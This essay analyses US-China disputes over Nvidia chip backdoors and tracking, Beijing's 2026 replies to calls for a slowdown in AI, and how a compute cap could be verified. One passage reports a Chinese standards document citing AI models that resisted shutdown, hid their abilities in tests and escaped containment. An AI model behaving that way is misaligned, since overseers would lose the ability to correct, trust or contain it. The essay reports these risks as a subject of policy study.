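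No public evidence shows that the H20 had a backdoor, remote shutdown or active tracking. The Cyberspace Administration published no tests, and Nvidia offered no evidence beyond its own denial. Nvidia could probably have added tracking to the H20, though. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites working prototypes of location software on Nvidia's H100, which belongs to the same generation of chips.

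### Discouragement, then a quota

State media took up the allegation at once, though in pieces with less authority than an editorial. On 1 August, *People's Daily* published a commentary saying that Nvidia had to produce convincing proof of security to regain the market's trust. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote on 10 August that the H20 was neither advanced nor safe and that buyers were free to refuse it.

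The government's private messages to companies probably mattered more than its questioning of Nvidia. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that the authorities had sent companies notices over several weeks discouraging them from using the H20. The notices discouraged its use most strongly for government and national security work, including work by private companies.

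In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The tool is for customers' use, so it is consistent with what Nvidia wrote in August. But Foster said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could implement the tracking proposed in his bill, while the company's trade association was publicly calling it "potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

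By then the trade had moved on to the H200, a much stronger chip. In January 2026 BIS allowed Nvidia to sell it to China, but Nvidia had to pay part of the revenue to the US government, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that this increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. The fear is easier to understand here than with the H20, because each chip must physically pass through the country whose government China suspects.

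By mid-May the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said the Chinese "chose not to" buy. According to Fudan University's analysis, the American conditions on the sales were to blame at least as much as China's choice.

In July, Beijing relented a little and told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000, about a quarter of what Washington had approved by May. A week later the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

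ByteDance and Tencent received the first known deliveries of H200 chips in August, under import licences that China grants case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland. For most of the licensed chips, that means Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

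### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The bill that prompted the summons is still not law, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026. That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", not necessarily electronic, on advanced chips sent abroad. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists periodic audits at the customer's site, certificates from a US-headquartered company that controls the chips, and signals timed by a trusted server. The department would choose the mechanism. Rehman objects that periodic audits are easy to defeat, because a customer who knows the date can move the chips beforehand.

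In July congressional leaders moved to add the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

A scandal over Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore company, increased support for the bills in the autumn. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed all three. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval they needed to go into the defence bill. The full Congress still had to vote, and on 7 December *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) quoted a sponsor of one of the other bills urging it to do so.

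### Why Beijing did it

Some of the security concern was probably sincere. American politicians were openly planning to put tracking into chips sold abroad, and one of them wanted chips that could be prevented from starting. Any security service would take that seriously, and the United States has restricted Huawei's telecoms equipment on similar suspicions. The strong wording about government work and the State Security warning ten days before the summons both fit this reading.

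Support for Chinese chipmakers, however, explains the quota much better than security does. The quota allows companies enough foreign chips to keep training models while leaving most of the market to Huawei and its rivals. Security does not explain why Beijing let in some H200s that had been through American hands, since a chip with a backdoor is dangerous in any number. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and remained committed to self-sufficiency. The State Security ministry's advice to use Chinese chips served both security and the domestic chip industry.

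The case that the summons was meant as bargaining pressure rests mainly on timing. Chen (2025) noted in *For Nvidia* that it came days after US-Chinese trade talks in Stockholm. A summons takes little effort and is easy to drop, and by turning down the H20, Beijing signaled that Washington had not conceded much. But the American bill and the AI Action Plan explain the date just as well, and no official publicly attached a demand to the summons. Bargaining may have influenced when the regulator acted, but it explains little of what followed, since Beijing went on restricting purchases long after the trade truce of October 2025.

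Most likely, the American tracking plans genuinely worried Beijing, and that worry was also useful to an industrial policy it already had.

### Tracking by whom?

Read literally, the notice is a bad sign for verification, because the regulator listed tracking as a security risk in its own right, alongside remote shutdown, and did not suggest that some kinds of tracking might be acceptable.

But a US company would have built the only tracking in question, under a US law, to enforce export controls against China. The March 2026 text covers more than smuggled chips, because it applies to advanced chips sent to any foreign country. On its face, that includes H200s sold legally to Tencent, and one of the possible methods is an audit on the customer's premises. China would have no say in which method was used or who ran the server.

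The Chinese government also keeps track of chips itself, through a licensing system for the H200 that records who is buying, how many and for what purpose. This makes the narrower reading more plausible, that China objects only to tracking that a rival alone controls. That is still an inference, because no Chinese official in this affair said China would accept a shared system.

A shared system would have to differ from the one in the American bill in ways that engineers can specify. Both governments would need to inspect the code, approve every update and receive the results, and it would have to be impossible to shut the chip down by command. The last condition is the hardest to prove, because it requires showing that a chip with billions of parts has no shutdown function. Nvidia could not prove this about the H20 with a press statement, and it is unclear what materials would have satisfied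 the regulator.

Signal timing would also be too crude to verify a compute cap. It can show that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to China, but it cannot find a hidden cluster inside China or the United States. Inspectors under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would need to know which building each chip was in and something about what it was doing. They would have to track Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. American inspectors would then rely on hardware designed in China, and would want the same proof from Huawei that the Cyberspace Administration demanded from Nvidia.

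## China's answers in 2026 to proposals to slow frontier AI

Beijing's reactions to chip controls and chip tracking are indirect evidence, because in both cases Washington was acting against China. In 2026 Chinese officials had to respond to proposals, mostly from Americans, to slow AI development everywhere. In July, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) described a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that developing superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. In September the heads of three leading American AI companies called for a slower pace. Reporters then asked the Chinese foreign ministry about slowing AI but not about compute, so its answers are relevant to a compute cap only because a cap is one way to slow AI.

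### Xi Jinping on loss of control

Xi Jinping made the year's most authoritative statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. His *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also said that, with AI advancing "at a staggering speed", countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes that line. MIRI also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

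In AI safety research, loss of control means that people cannot stop an AI system from acting against their wishes. Supporters of a compute cap want to prevent this, so it matters that China's leader named it. But Xi did not suggest slowing down. He told the conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity" and wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability". Right after the sentence on human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is China's usual complaint about American chip controls.

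### The September replies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development of their most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Two days later a Reuters reporter asked the foreign ministry for comment. In the same question, the reporter mentioned Amodei's view that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security, according to the Chinese text of the exchange in Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026).

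Guo Jiakun, the spokesperson, replied that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI. He added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to the official English version, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese phrase translated as "fear-mongering", 威胁叙事, means "threat narratives", and the reporter had just quoted Amodei on the threat from China. Guo was therefore probably objecting to the claim that China is a threat at least as much as to the slowdown, although in English he seems to be dismissing warnings about AI. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that both presidents had rejected the idea of a slowdown. In Xi's case, that goes further than what Guo said.

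On 15 September a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to elaborate, and asked how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. He said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve measures against loss of control, which is close to what Xi said in July. He said China took AI's risks seriously and wanted to prevent misuse, but he did not discuss biological weapons. He also said that a few countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution by themselves, and that China supported the UN as the main channel.

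Guo also cited the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities had published the day before. It comes from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI. In MIRI's translation, TC260 wrote that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" that includes "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help make better ones. It warned that the speed and direction of this process might exceed human control. It also listed deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks of AI models, and mentioned industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests or broke out of containment.

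This is close to the reasoning behind the American calls for a slowdown, but the passages MIRI quotes call for "attention and vigilance", which a developer can supply without slowing down. A standards committee also ranks far below Xi, though Guo gave the document some diplomatic weight by using it.

State media were more hostile than Guo. The day after his second reply, the *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cited Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. The article is weak evidence of policy, but the experts' suspicion has some basis, since Amodei linked the slowdown to keeping China from leading.

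### Mao Ning's answer in December

The most direct question came on 8 December. According to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), a Bloomberg reporter told the foreign ministry that Amodei opposed a pause by the American industry alone, but thought everyone should act if a pause could be global, verifiable and include China. The reporter asked whether China agreed to such coordinated measures to slow AI down.

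Mao Ning said that China had noted the remarks. She said that AI should develop in a direction that benefits humanity, and that governments should judge precisely how much to regulate it and make timely improvements to measures against loss of control. She called for "true multilateralism" and said that China supports in-depth exchanges and practical cooperation on AI safety at the UN and other multilateral platforms, leading to a global governance framework with broad consensus.

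This is neither a yes nor a no. Mao did not mention a pause, a slower pace or verification.

Most of her wording was already in Guo's answer of 15 September, including the phrases on regulation, loss of control and broad consensus. She left out Guo's opening about how fast AI is advancing, his remark that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem, and the complaint about threat narratives. Her offer of in-depth exchanges and practical cooperation specifically on safety was new. She also referred to "the UN and other multilateral platforms", which is slightly broader than naming the UN as the main channel.

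The change in tone is real but easy to overrate. Guo was answering a question that included an accusation against China, while the question to Mao was closer to an invitation. Mao also mostly reused approved sentences, as a spokesperson without new instructions would. Her answer does show that the ministry chose not to refuse in public, although it had condemned the American remote-access rule without hesitation three weeks earlier.

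Some Chinese news reports left out parts of the reporter's question. Zhang's *Global Times* report, *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* (2026), kept the question about a coordinated slowdown but dropped the condition that it be verifiable. State television's version, reproduced by National Business Daily in *外交部：人工智能的发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (2026), said only that Mao was answering a question about AI development.

Mao's call for multilateralism could make a deal between Washington and Beijing harder. When a reporter asked her on 16 November about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, she said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive small circles" (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*, 2026), much as the Initiative does. But China does make bilateral agreements on AI, including several with the United States that year.

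### What Xi and Trump agreed

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, the first since a single round of talks in May 2024. The ministry gave no agenda, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Both governments could pursue that aim while building ever larger models. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but in July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said they were reportedly set for September.

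During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House also said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the agreement on the term does not show a shared concern about machines smarter than people. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American term and would seek common ground (CRI's *외교부 대변인, 인공지능 문제 관련 기자 질문에 답변* (2026)). In the Chinese account of the next meeting, Xi still said "artificial intelligence".

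The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement, which would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that covered only nuclear weapons.

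None of these agreements limits compute, training runs or the pace of development. The United States is at least as much to blame for this as China. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only "guardrails" the United States needed were a strong and smart president, as Forlini reported. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead over China and that the government had curtailed remote access to chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Beijing has therefore not had to decide whether to accept a limit that Washington would also accept.

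The chip dispute also remained unresolved. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Would China sign?

MIRI is the most hopeful of the analysts. In its memo, last updated in October, it argues that China has signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to work with others on AI governance. Besides Xi's speech and Framework 3.0, MIRI cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In 2023 Ambassador Zhang Jun told the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi, a scientist who helps lead China's AI safety institute, signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

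These quotations show that senior Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but MIRI supports a treaty and chose them to help make the case for one. The memo quotes Xi on human control and stops just before his sentence on national security. It leaves out both of Guo's replies, although MIRI updated it a month after them. Several of the people quoted are scholars who do not speak for the state.

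Chinese scholars who support cooperation mostly want measures narrower than a cap. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping US-Chinese framework "unrealistic" in May and recommended narrow work, such as technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises for AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to share testing methods and incident reports, but said China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone. According to AI Safety in China, one senior legal scholar went further and argued that China's central government should have the power to pause AI systems that pose existential risks. The proposal concerns only Chinese law, but such a power could make it easier for China to carry out a treaty.

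*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should seek a mutual deal and be ready to threaten "throttling" to get one. The prediction fits the Chinese record well, but the threat is risky. If throttling meant tighter chip controls, Beijing could take it as proof that the slowdown was another form of containment. In 2025 it answered such pressure with controls on rare earths.

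*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, gives another reason for scepticism. It argues that the 2024 understanding on keeping AI out of nuclear decisions required little of China, and so is a poor template for agreements that would constrain China's AI development. CFR notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, then signed agreements on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months. Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare with AI. The US and China now have an incident channel similar to the hotline, but no agreement comparable to the test ban.

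The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, opposes arms control with China from the opposite premise, that China has "a strong preference" for international arms control on AI. A government that is behind has an obvious reason to want a limit on the leader, and one that expects to cheat has another. But Mao's answer in December would be hard to explain if Beijing were so eager. The worry that China would cheat is a better argument against an agreement, and only verification can address it.

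### Precedents from arms control

The oldest precedent, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States proposed it in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research face some of the same obstacles. It also offers a reason for limited cooperation: no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States shared information during the Cold War about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

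Later nuclear treaties are more useful models for inspection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), a paper on compute growth and verifying AI restraint, cites American planning for START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons. START inspectors could count missiles, but verifying a compute cap takes more than counting chips. Inspectors would also have to learn what the chips are doing, which risks exposing a company's algorithms or a government's secrets.

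War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* divides verification into four questions: what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else inspectors learn in the process, and whether they would detect a breach in time. It suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. It also warns that verification cannot give the parties an interest in restraint if they have none.

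At the speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 hidden H100s would take about 29 days to pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10,000 would take about three days. Inspectors who came every three months would be too late in either case. These times will shrink as chips get faster, so an inspection schedule that works in the treaty's first year may fail in its third.

It is also unsettled who would do the inspecting. In *Who Watches?*, a short study of past arms-control agreements, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found that the type of inspection depends mainly on whether an agreement has two parties or many. They recommend bilateral oversight of AI labs in the near term, while governments prepare a multilateral body. China says it prefers multilateral platforms, but those would probably take longest to build.

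### A worked example with unequal sides

Even perfect inspection does not settle what the limit should be, and the choice matters a great deal when one side starts ahead. In an illustrative case, the leader has 5 million H100-equivalents and the follower has 1 million. Each uses a fifth of its chips for its largest training run, which lasts 100 days at 40% of peak speed. The five-to-one ratio is within the range that Rhodium Group projects for 2030.

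| Rule | Leader's largest run (FLOP) | Follower's largest run (FLOP) | Leader's chips | Follower's chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement, at the start | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 0.7 × 10²⁷ | 5 million | 1 million |
| Equal ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁷ | 0.7 × 10²⁷ | 5 million | 1 million |
| Equal ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 5 million | 1 million |
| Freeze of both chip stocks | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 0.7 × 10²⁷ | 5 million | 1 million |
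| Follower catches up, then both freeze | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 million | 5 million |

The effect of an equal ceiling on training runs depends on how high it is. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the leader must cut its largest run by more than two thirds, while the follower loses nothing and can reach the ceiling with 45% more chips. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty, both sides must give up their large runs. The leader's chips would reach that ceiling in 42 minutes and the follower's in about three and a half hours, so the difference in hardware no longer affects the size of a new model. The leader still has five times as many chips for running models and for small experiments, and it keeps the models it has already trained.

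A freeze bars both sides equally from adding chips, but it makes the trailing side's disadvantage permanent. Salib expects China to refuse this deal. Chinese leaders would find it attractive only if they expected to fall further behind without it.

Under the last rule, the leader stops adding chips while the follower grows. The follower catches up in about 2.3 years if its stock doubles every year, or in about four years if it grows by 50% a year. By then, the two sides' combined stock has risen from 6 million chips to 10 million, which is odd for a safety agreement. The leader also has to trust the follower to stop at 5 million, when the follower will be stronger than it was at signing and need the deal less. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to this after Bessent's remarks in November.

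Negotiators could combine the rules. A low ceiling on training runs would bind both sides from the first day. China, as the follower, could keep adding monitored chips to run existing models, which would give it the data centres it wants, and the United States would not have to let China train larger models than American ones. But American officials would have to relax the chip controls, and Chinese officials would have to let someone check how the new chips were used.
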